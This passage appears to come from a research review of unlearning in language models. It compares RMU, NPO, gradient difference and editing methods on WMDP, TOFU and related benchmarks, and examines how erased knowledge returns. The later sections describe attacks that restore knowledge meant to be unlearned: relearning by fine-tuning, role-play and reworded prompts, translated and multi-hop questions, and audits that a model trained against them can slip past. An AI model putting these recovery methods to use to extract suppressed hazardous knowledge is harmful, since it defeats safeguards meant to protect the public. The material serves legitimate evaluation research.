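RMU worked on Mistral but achieved almost nothing on the other three models. Applying the same formula to the average of Zephyr's two WMDP scores gives 0.27 before RMU and 0.40 after, very close to Mistral's result. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, so the well-known 2024 result may have been unusually favorable. Atil and colleagues found that the best value of α varied greatly between models, so RMU might do better on the other three with more tuning.

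Their own method measures the angle between activations instead of the distance and adjusts α during training. It had the best score on three models, but the zero for Llama means that the model's MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on Zephyr and the smaller Phi-1.5. Its method uses a projection to limit the edit's effect on retained knowledge.

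These models are all much smaller than current leading systems, and unlearning may do less damage to larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family kept more of their other abilities after unlearning, while forgetting about as much as smaller ones. But they measured this on invented authors, and hazardous science may be harder to separate from the rest of what a model knows.

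### Where the cost falls

In TOFU, unlearning did the most damage to knowledge similar to what was removed. Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama 2 7B forget ten invented authors. Its answers got much worse for the other invented authors and somewhat worse for real authors, while its answers to general questions barely changed. The reference model is trained on the other 190 invented authors but not on these ten, so forgetting the ten doesn't require losing knowledge of the rest. That loss came from the method, and the theorems on memorization don't predict it.

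WMDP showed the same pattern with real subjects. Early RMU left Zephyr's scores in college biology and college computer science roughly intact, but greatly reduced its scores in virology and computer security, even on introductory questions. Li, Pan and colleagues concluded that the method unlearned too much. They attributed this to the retain set, because general Wikipedia text gave the model little indication of which virology knowledge to keep.

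Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points in that experiment. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so the average can change little even when a model loses its knowledge of two. If a model's scores in both virology and computer security dropped from 50% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, its average would fall by 0.9 points with every subject weighted equally. Most users might never notice, but the model would be much less useful to people who rely on it for vaccine research or network defense. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model.

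In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the unlearning of individual facts in Llama 3.2 3B. They used FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people that models learn in pretraining. The table gives accuracy on facts to forget and facts to keep, along with a score on general benchmarks.

| Method | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
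| No unlearning | 91.9% | 89.2% | 57.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 81.0% | 55.8 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 77.8% | 56.3 |
| NPO | 0.0% | 56.3% | 52.6 |

RMU lowered accuracy on the facts to keep by 11.4 points and the general score by 1.1. NPO lowered accuracy on those facts far more, so a method that resists total collapse is not necessarily precise. The zeros in the first column are suspicious because the questions are multiple-choice, and a model that lacked the facts would sometimes guess correctly. The unlearned models must either avoid the right option or fail to choose any, and a retrained reference model would probably do neither.

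Closed-form editing also damages nearby knowledge. Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 facts from the same Llama model with a version of their method that finds the edit step by step. The average probability of the old answers fell from 22.1% to zero, but accuracy on neighboring questions also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 12.9 to 13.1, so a test of general fluency would have missed this loss.

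An earlier editing method, AlphaEdit, did less damage to the neighboring facts, leaving 15.7%, but it removed less of the target. When Lin and colleagues reworded the questions, the old answers still had an average probability of 10.2% after AlphaEdit and 5.1% after their method. Gradient ascent without a retain term removed the answers completely, but it also removed the neighboring facts and the model's ability to write normal text. On a second dataset, Lin and colleagues' method lowered the probability of the old answers only from 33.8% to 25.3%, so even short factual answers can be hard to remove in bulk.

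### When a change is not damage

Some loss near the target may be unavoidable. A model that had never trained on papers about making viruses more transmissible would probably know less about related virology too. This loss counts as damage when the unlearned model is compared with the original, but not when it is compared with a model retrained without those papers. Losing introductory virology is damage by either comparison, because the retrained model would still have textbooks in its training data.

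Li, Tao and colleagues raised a similar problem in October 2026 for models that continue to learn after unlearning. Some researchers try to make unlearning last by simulating later fine-tuning and training the model to keep the target knowledge suppressed afterward. They check retained abilities only before the simulated fine-tuning, so a model that had become slow to learn anything new could pass. A developer could instead check those abilities after the fine-tuning, but would then have to decide which answers to expect. Requiring the same answers as before would penalize the useful changes fine-tuning is meant to make, as well as harmful ones.

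Let $\theta_0$ be the weights after ordinary unlearning, $\theta_\phi$ the weights with the added protection, and Δ the change made by later fine-tuning. Li, Tao and colleagues considered comparing $\theta_\phi+\Delta$ with either $\theta_0$, the model before the update, or $\theta_0+\Delta$, which has received the same update. They propose the second, because what the model learned from the update then appears on both sides of the comparison, and the penalty applies only to changes caused by the protection.

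They tested this on a Llama model that had unlearned two of TOFU's invented authors. One version was trained to match the model before the update, and the other to match the updated model. The two scored almost equally on retained questions, at 93.1 and 92.9. After further training to classify news stories, the first reached 78.9% accuracy and the second 85.2%. A test of existing knowledge would therefore have missed the six-point difference in how well the two versions learned a new task.

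In the same experiment, gradient difference harmed the model in a way that did not show up on ordinary benchmarks. A model that had never unlearned anything reached 86.7% on the news task, compared with 82.0% for one that had unlearned the two authors without added protection. Yet unlearning slightly raised the model's general score, from 91.5 to 92.9.

The argument does not apply to the losses on FaithUn, which appeared after unlearning but before any further training. Adding the new method to RMU raised accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep from 77.8% to 87.5%, close to the original 89.2%, while accuracy on the facts it was meant to forget stayed at zero. So most of the damage was avoidable, at least for this model and these facts.

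### What multiple-choice tests leave out

WMDP tests whether a model can pick the right option out of four. Someone trying to make a weapon would need the model to plan a procedure, explain each step and work out why an experiment had failed. Li, Pan and colleagues accept that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows to do this. They consider a low score better evidence of safety, since a model that lacks the component facts probably cannot give much help.

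After RMU, a low score could also mean that the question scrambled the model's activations before the model could use facts it still stored. To check, Li, Pan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half the questions to read the correct option from the activations, then tested it on the other half. At every layer, it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but failed after 2,500 on the unlearned one. But a simple classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, two questions are a small sample, and the unlearned model could still regain hazardous knowledge through further training.

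The average score also doesn't show whether a model retains any particular fact. Zephyr's 31.2% in biology is consistent with retaining 8% of the answers and guessing the rest, and that 8% could be the most useful to an attacker. A model could score exactly 25% and still retain a rare detail that no question covers. WMDP excludes the most sensitive details by design, so developers are least able to check whether a model has lost the facts they most want to remove.

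Multiple-choice tests are an equally incomplete measure of the useful abilities a model loses through unlearning. After unlearning, a model might pass MMLU's virology questions but be worse at helping a vaccine researcher find out why a cell culture died. Measuring that loss would require testing the model on harmless laboratory problems before and after unlearning.

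## Whether rare facts are easier or harder to unlearn

Two studies appear to have conflicting results on whether rare or common knowledge is harder to remove from a model. In one, memorized images, which tend to be unusual, were harder to unlearn. In the other, popular facts were harder to unlearn than obscure ones. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different criteria for successful unlearning.

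### Memorized images

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, calculated Feldman's memorization score for every training image in CIFAR-100 and a similar collection, CIFAR-10. From each collection they made three forget sets of 3,000 images: those with the lowest scores, those with scores closest to 0.5 and those with the highest. They then compared unlearned models with a retrained reference model, using a measure they call "tug-of-war":

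$$\text{ToW}=(1-d_F)(1-d_R)(1-d_T).$$

Here $d_F$, $d_R$ and $d_T$ are the differences in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retain set and new images. A score of 1 means the two models are equally accurate on all three.

Most methods scored lower when the forget set had higher memorization scores. This follows partly from the definition of memorization. Suppose the original model labels every image in the forget set correctly. A reference model might still get 99% of the barely memorized images right, because it can learn the same thing from other images, but only 20% of the highly memorized ones. If the developer does nothing, ToW is then about 0.99 for the first set and 0.20 for the second. Unlearning highly memorized images requires a bigger change to the model, so more can go wrong.

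After unlearning, however, accuracy on the forget sets fell substantially for the highly memorized images, while many of the models still labeled the barely memorized ones correctly. The highly memorized images would therefore have been easier to unlearn if the goal had been to make the model fail on the forget set.

Methods that retrain the model on wrong labels for the forgotten images did better on highly memorized images than on barely memorized ones. These methods sharply reduce accuracy, which is appropriate for images the reference model would get wrong but makes the model fail on ordinary images the reference model would get right.

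Zhao and colleagues used this difference to improve unlearning. They split a mixed forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images into three equal groups by memorization score and unlearned one group at a time. SalUn, a relabeling method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.731 on the whole set at once and 0.887 on the three groups in turn. Splitting the set at random gave 0.727, so the improvement came from grouping the images by memorization. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorized group alone, fine-tuning on retained images for the middle group, and using SalUn only for the most memorized group. On CIFAR-100, a version of gradient difference worked best for all three groups, so the best method also depends on the data.

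Unlearning was also harder when the model represented the forget set and the retain set similarly, which Zhao and colleagues call *entanglement*. All three memorization groups, including the highly memorized images, overlapped considerably with the retained images, so a model can represent an image much like others even if it looks unusual to a person.

### Popular and obscure facts

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 11,600 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They ranked the facts by the average monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. The forget set, the facts each model was meant to unlearn, was the most or least popular 5%, 10% or 15%. They fine-tuned each model on all the facts so that it would know as many as possible, then applied four unlearning methods.

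The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 10% forget sets. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. "Other facts" are the 80% of the collection in neither forget set.

| Method | Rare facts to forget | Other facts | Popular facts to forget | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
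| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones and that removing them does more collateral damage. Gradient difference and RMU fit the first claim, since both removed less of the popular set than of the rare set. But gradient ascent and NPO removed far more of the popular set, so it isn't surprising that they also did more damage when removing it.

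A fairer comparison divides the score lost on other facts by the score lost on the facts to forget. For gradient ascent, this ratio is 0.36 for rare facts and 0.72 for popular ones, which supports the conclusion about damage. For NPO, the ratios are nearly the same, at 0.26 and 0.27. With 15% forget sets and a lower learning rate, gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts to 0.499 while other facts stayed at 0.842. The same settings barely affected rare facts, which stayed at 0.941. This contradicts the study's statement that popular facts consistently need more aggressive settings. Every experiment used the same random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

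The results for Google's Gemma 7B fit the conclusion better. Gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. But Gemma's starting scores show that it had learned the rare facts poorly even after fine-tuning, and a weakly learned fact may be easy to disrupt for that reason alone.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears in training data. Millions of people may read about a famous actor, but only a few documents may name the actor's primary school.

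### Counting repetitions directly

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, controlled how often facts appeared in the training data by training small GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. For one-sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies per person, with the same details in varied wording.

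The models then unlearned answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent people. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when Krishnan and colleagues had the model complete a partial biography, it gave the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group than for the infrequent group. A test that used only questions would have missed this difference. Larger models kept even more of the biographical information while failing the questions.

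Training the models to answer "I don't know" left their ability to complete biographies above 98% for both groups. Frequency made no difference with this method because it removed almost none of the knowledge.

Each infrequent biography appears only once in the data, but the models were trained on that data 100 times and learned the biographies thoroughly. A large language model trained on an obscure page only once or twice might retain its contents much less firmly.

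Krishnan and colleagues also tested unlearning on OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and compared groups of 100 facts whose typical counts differed by a factor of at least 100. When unlearning caused the same loss of other abilities, the model still answered reworded questions about the frequent facts more often than questions about the rare ones. Even when it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts, it could still judge whether a stated answer was true, scoring at least 99%.

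This is stronger evidence than page views that repetition makes facts harder to unlearn. In real text, however, frequent facts also tend to have more connections to other facts, and the OLMo experiment can't separate the two effects. The GPT-2 experiment isolates the effect of repetition because Krishnan and colleagues generated the details of every biography in the same random way.

### How the training text states a fact

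The number of different wordings of a fact that a model was trained on also matters. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned language models on invented facts, using either one sentence per fact or three paraphrases. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or *task vectors*. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the facts to be unlearned, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

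To compare the models, Wu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of unlearning and plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be kept survived as the target knowledge fell. The area under this curve is 0.5 if both fall at the same rate, and higher if the target knowledge falls faster. Models trained on paraphrases did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of the comparisons adjusted for how well each model knew the facts beforehand, and in those the average improvement was only about 0.03.

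In a later version of the paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) reconciled this result with the finding that repetition makes unlearning harder. They paraphrased the facts to forget and the facts to keep separately. Unlearning became harder when only the facts to forget had several paraphrases, and easier when only the facts to keep had them. When both had them, unlearning was easier overall. The GPT-2 experiment resembles the first case, because the frequent people had many versions of their biographies and the retained people did not. It seems that a fact is hard to remove when the model has learned it more robustly than the knowledge around it.

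Mixing facts in one passage had a larger effect. When a paragraph about a person contained both facts to forget and facts to keep, the area under the curve was mostly close to 0.5, which means unlearning damaged both almost equally. Giving each fact its own sentence raised the area by 0.09 to 0.14. Choosing to forget everything about certain people, so that whole paragraphs belonged to the forget set, raised it by 0.02 to 0.13.

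### Facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues studied only facts that their models learned in fine-tuning, and *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and MUSE have the same limitation. Developers who want to remove hazardous science must remove knowledge learned in pretraining, which may be harder to unlearn.

The popularity study doesn't separate facts learned in pretraining from facts learned in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts but only 0.051 on the least popular 15%. Afterwards it scored at least 0.97 on both. The model had learned about half of the popular facts during pretraining, but nearly all the rare ones during a short round of fine-tuning. If facts from fine-tuning are easier to remove, that alone could make rare facts seem easier to unlearn.

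*How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (2024) reports that facts learned in pretraining were harder to remove than invented facts learned in fine-tuning, and attributes this to the many connections that real people and companies have in pretraining data. Among the pretraining facts, unlearning worked less well on the bank Goldman Sachs than on William Shakespeare, whom the study treats as less interconnected. Shakespeare is also famous, so fame alone doesn't explain the difference. But a comparison of two names can't establish a general rule, and the real and invented facts differed in other ways besides when the model learned them.

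Connections between facts could make them harder to remove, because similar facts share weights. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) measured this overlap. The weight change that makes a model less likely to name Paris as the capital of France also makes it less likely to name Madrid as the capital of Spain, with 84% as strong an effect. Most of what the model represents while answering concerns capitals or countries in general. A rare fact of the same form would probably share many of these representations, so rarity does not guarantee that a developer can remove a fact without damaging similar ones.

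Connections to other knowledge don't always protect a fact from unlearning. Shah (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored how closely facts were tied to the rest of a model's knowledge and checked which ones the model could still recall after unlearning. Closely tied facts survived more often under a method first used to remove knowledge of Harry Potter (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33), but less often under gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other predictions (−0.14 to −0.25). These correlations are weak, and their direction depends on the method, so a developer can't predict which facts will survive without considering the method used.

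### How far the findings agree

The image study and the popularity study define success in opposite ways for common knowledge. Suppose a forget set contains one of a thousand pages that name Paris as the capital of France. If unlearning left the model unchanged, Zhao and colleagues would count that as a success, because a model retrained without that page would still know the answer. Borisiuk and colleagues would count it as a complete failure, because they want the fact itself removed.

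The apparent conflict shrinks if the forget set contains all thousand pages. A model retrained without them would be much less likely to know the popular fact, so unlearning has to change the model a great deal for both that fact and the singleton. The experiments on repetition suggest that the popular fact is also harder to remove. The curvature edit damaged recall of rare relations most, which fits this pattern.

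The evidence mostly suggests that rare facts are easier to unlearn, if the goal is only to make a model stop giving an answer. Krishnan and colleagues provide the best support, since the popularity study has mixed results and a serious confound. Image studies are weaker evidence because some highly memorized images are simply mislabeled.

None of these experiments removed a fact that a large model had learned from a single document in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues found that models often store rare facts that they can't readily recall, so such facts may look easier to remove than they are.

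### A detail in one source or in many

Suppose only one report gives the exact temperature for a step in making a toxic compound. If a model has learned it, a developer could probably suppress the answer with a fairly weak edit. Preserving what the model learned from the rest of the report may be harder. If the same paragraph explains how to handle the compound safely, the results on mixed passages suggest that unlearning could damage both pieces of knowledge. Training on separate statements of the temperature instead of the original paragraph might help, but Wu and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem when the model had first learned the facts together.

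A detail repeated in many places needs a stronger edit, and ten versions were enough to make a clear difference in the GPT-2 experiment. A temperature that spreads from the report to a few forums could therefore become noticeably harder to remove long before it is common knowledge. Stronger edits also risk erasing other facts. When Borisiuk and colleagues doubled the learning rate for gradient ascent on the rarest 15% of facts, the score on those facts fell from 0.941 to 0.021, but the score on other facts also fell, from 0.985 to 0.038.

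A developer could split the forget set by frequency, using weak edits for obscure details and stronger ones for repeated details. The developer could not use Zhao and colleagues' best method, which leaves the least memorized examples alone. That is reasonable for a privacy request about one document, but it would leave the most widely repeated dangerous knowledge in the model. Counting repetitions also requires access to the pretraining data and a way to recognize the same detail in different words. Krishnan and colleagues could count pairs of names, such as France and Paris, but a laboratory procedure can't be reduced to such a simple search.

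## How unlearned knowledge comes back

Most of the experiments on rare and common facts measured whether a model stopped giving an answer. Recovery experiments test whether it still stores the fact. If the fact returns without anyone supplying it, then unlearning only hid it, and actually removing it could cause a different loss of other abilities than the one measured.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

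*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes the cleanest of these experiments. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the birthdays of unrelated people. The developer makes the model unlearn all of them, and then an attacker retrains it on some and tests it on the rest. The model can't work out Boris's birthday from Anna's, so if it gives Boris's correctly after being retrained on Anna's, unlearning had hidden the date without deleting it.

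Deeb and Roger also define what deletion would require. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, *U* the unlearning method, and *Y* the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where *I* is mutual information. If the true year had been 1949, the model would have trained on 1949, but the weights after unlearning should look the same either way. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in. High accuracy means the information is still in the weights. Low accuracy may only mean that the attack was too weak.

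They tested Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Three of their datasets contained facts from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They divided the facts to unlearn in each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four parts and tested on the fifth. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that the result would not depend on a single format. Their measure was

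$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the held-out part. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. This slightly overstates how much came back, because guessing raises both accuracies. If the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered a little over four-fifths of the knowledge.

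The retain term, which protects accuracy on material the model is meant to keep, might have prevented the methods from removing more. To check, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on that material fell to 25%, the level of guessing. After retraining, the model still scored well on the held-out event years. Gradient difference without any retain term often failed in the same way. Because the facts often survived even when accuracy on other material was sacrificed, a conflict between forgetting and accuracy can't be the main reason the methods failed.

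The fourth dataset contained invented people with random birth years, which the model learned by fine-tuning. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, close to what real deletion would produce. In a control experiment, a model that had never trained on the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored 95%, complete deletion could therefore still give a recovery rate of about 33%.

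These birth years resemble the obituary birthdays more than any other facts in the study do, and two simple methods seem to have removed nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that this was easy because fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that process both images and text, which forgot pretrained knowledge more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning. It also explains that the two cases are not comparable, because a model can forget what it learned in fine-tuning without losing other knowledge by going back to its earlier weights. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, forgetting pretrained knowledge must reduce what the model knows about other things.

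The model learned the event years during pretraining, but they are well known and probably appear in many documents. Deeb and Roger's results therefore also don't cover facts that a model learned from a single document.

Deeb and Roger's test could also miss hidden facts, because retraining on some facts might reveal others only if unlearning had hidden them all in the same way. To examine this, they built a model that was certain to still contain the facts after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until it answered 98% correctly, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The model had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, so it could not suppress every birthday. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the rest. The test might still fail if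 a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

### Whether topic or sentence structure matters

Work by Hu and colleagues (2025) suggests that an attacker who has none of the unlearned facts can recover them by training the model on loosely related public text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the experiments. Hu and colleagues had a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on short GPT-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions gave only general information, such as Harry's date of birth, yet the model reproduced the passage again. Nobody could reconstruct the passage from such descriptions, so it must have remained in the weights.

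A later benchmark from the same group, BLUR, sorted training texts by how closely their topic matched the unlearned material, and concluded that training on closer topics brings back more of that material. Yoon and colleagues disputed this in February 2026, pointing out that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models received more training than others. BLUR also measured recovery at a single point in training, although recovery rises and falls as training continues.

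When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless mock Latin worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. However, the score counts words shared with the original model's answer, so a model would also score higher if it had only gone back to writing normal sentences.

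Yoon and colleagues' own experiment gives clearer evidence. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by training the model on one of two sets of questions. The first set named the forgotten authors and asked for other details, such as their birthplaces. The second set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. When the model had unlearned the authors through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the names, but the second restored forgotten names within a few training steps.

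Their proposed explanation starts with the repetitive wording of the forget set. Many of its answers contain a stock phrase like "the full name of the author is", followed by a name. Gradient ascent makes both less likely, but it suppresses the phrase more than the names because the phrase appears in so many examples. Training on similar questions restores the phrase, and the model can then complete it with a name it never lost.

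This explanation only partly fits Deeb and Roger's results. Their retraining and test questions were both multiple-choice, but they had unlearned the facts from plain statements, so unlearning had not suppressed the multiple-choice format. In both studies, though, retraining restored knowledge without covering related topics. Deeb and Roger, for example, restored answers about business by training on subjects such as chemistry. A company that lets customers fine-tune an unlearned model therefore can't protect it just by rejecting training data on the forbidden topic.

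### Tests that only change the question

Users who cannot retrain a model may still recover a fact by asking for it differently. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, using four methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn two of TOFU's authors. Three of the methods looked excellent by the usual standard, with *p*-values above 0.9 when compared with a retrained reference model. A second language model then reworded the 40 questions about those authors in eight styles, such as role-play, and revised the attempts that failed. The average success rate of these attacks ranged from 72.8% against NPO to 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the original model.

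Gupta and colleagues counted an answer as a success if a judge model scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, so the 84.3% is not the share of forgotten facts that came back. A person checked ten answers and found three of the judge's decisions wrong. In one case, a model invented occupations for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. A model never trained on these authors would also make plausible guesses, and Gupta and colleagues do not report how often its answers would pass the threshold.

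The researchers highlight a model that correctly named Kuwait City as an author's birthplace, but the author's surname is Al-Kuwaiti, so the model could have guessed. A more convincing example is a model that reproduced, word for word, a sentence about the author winning the Prix Goncourt. The evidence supports the title of Microsoft Research's summary, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), but it doesn't show how often unlearned knowledge comes back.

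Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, without any of the other rewording. Only 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. An answer counted as a leak if it shared enough words with a reference answer, but they had not checked this threshold against human judgments. They also tested only the unlearned models, so it is unclear how well the original model could answer in Hindi about authors it had been trained on in English.

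*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that whether a model was judged to have forgotten could depend on the language used. It used a multilingual version of TOFU and relied mainly on one unlearning method that Gupta and colleagues did not test, so the effect of translation may depend on the method. Neither study covers facts from pretraining.

Indirect questions can also recover facts. A *multi-hop* question requires several facts to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that attacks recovered more with multi-hop questions than with direct ones on most of the models it tested. This held for five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. A developer who tests only direct questions about a dangerous detail could miss that the model still uses it in a longer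 answer.

Researchers with access to a model's output probabilities can detect knowledge that its answers don't show. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship program, examined public models that had unlearned the computer-security part of WMDP and found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives some of the figures. Some models scored close to 25% on the usual multiple-choice test, about what guessing would give. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 unlearned models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly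 before unlearning.

A model that knew nothing would do this on about a quarter of the questions, or somewhat more if the wording gave clues. The low multiple-choice scores of those 14 models were therefore misleading.

新智元 describes two ways that unlearning hid the models' knowledge. In some models, text about computer security disrupted the internal calculations. The methods that looked best on the multiple-choice test mostly worked this way. In others, including models trained with gradient ascent and NPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was then suppressed near the output. Both patterns leave the facts in the weights. In a few of the models, reversing the changes to a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made some of the correct answers the most probable again.

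### An audit of 398 models

If an unlearned model still forms the right answer internally, inspecting its internals might show how easily the knowledge will return. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 398 public models made with eight unlearning methods. Each model was supposed to have forgotten 20 of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark.

The audit asks a question that points to a forgotten author without giving the name, then checks whether the name appears in the model's internal activity. It does this with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how the activation $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ affects the activation $h_T$ at a later layer *T*, averaged over ordinary text:

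$$J_\ell=\mathbf{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad z_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Norm is the model's own rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts its final activations into a score for every token. $z_\ell$ ranks tokens by how strongly the activity at layer ℓ pushes the model toward them. An author counts as accessible if part of the name is among the top ten tokens at any examined layer and position. The audit uses only questions for which the model outputs no part of the name.

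Even a model that never trained on these authors will sometimes have part of a name among its top ten tokens by chance. Song and colleagues therefore compare the access rate *a* of each unlearned model with the rates of the retrained reference model and the original model:

$$\text{audit score}=\frac{a-a_{\text{reference}}}{a_{\text{original}}-a_{\text{reference}}}.$$

If the original model has a rate of 60%, the reference model 20% and the unlearned model 48%, the score is (48 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.70. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the reference model, and a score of 1 means that unlearning did not change internal access.

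Of the 398 models, 85% had more internal access than the reference, and for 73% the difference was statistically significant. The median score was 0.69. The median was 1.00 for models trained to answer "I don't know" by ordinary fine-tuning, which agrees with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that such training removes almost none of the knowledge. RMU had a median of 0.88. NPO did much better, with a median of 0.00, and only 26% of its models were significantly above the reference. Models made with the same method varied widely, so training settings mattered too.

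Song and colleagues then retrained a subset of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher audit scores recovered more (a correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps to recover (−0.70). A version of the audit that looked for words from the answers as well as names predicted the amount of recovery better (0.71). But the correlation was only 0.18 among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, so the audit is least informative about the models a developer would consider releasing.

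The audit also could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, the version Song and colleagues had chosen in advance ranked them correctly 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Using the model's output probabilities instead raised this only to 58.2%. A developer worried about one molecular structure therefore can't use the audit to find out whether it will return.

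One possible reason, which Song and colleagues take from earlier research, is that unlearning often blocks a route that a model uses to retrieve many facts. Retraining on a few authors would reopen the route for the others too, so recovery would depend more on the model as a whole than on traces of particular facts.

Research on ordinary fine-tuning, where nobody is trying to make the model forget, provides some evidence that lost facts can return. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that lost the ability to recall old facts while training on new ones, then partly regained it as training on the same new facts continued, even though the training data contained none of the old facts. Training had shifted the internal representations of all the old facts together, which hid the facts without erasing them, so a sudden loss of recall is not good evidence of deletion.

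A developer might try to remove hidden knowledge by training the model to get a low audit score. Song and colleagues did this by adding a term to the unlearning objective that penalizes internal access. The table compares the resulting model with others from the study. "Deletion depth" comes from a separate test that transplants activations between models, and higher values indicate deeper removal. "Revival" is the share of answers about held-out authors that came back after retraining.

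| Model | Audit score | Deletion depth | Revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, shallow removal | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep removal | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow removal | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep removal | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |

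The penalty lowered the audit score but increased revival and barely changed deletion depth. Training had kept the names out of the places the audit examined, but the model still stored them. An audit therefore stops being a reliable check on the result once developers use it as a training target.

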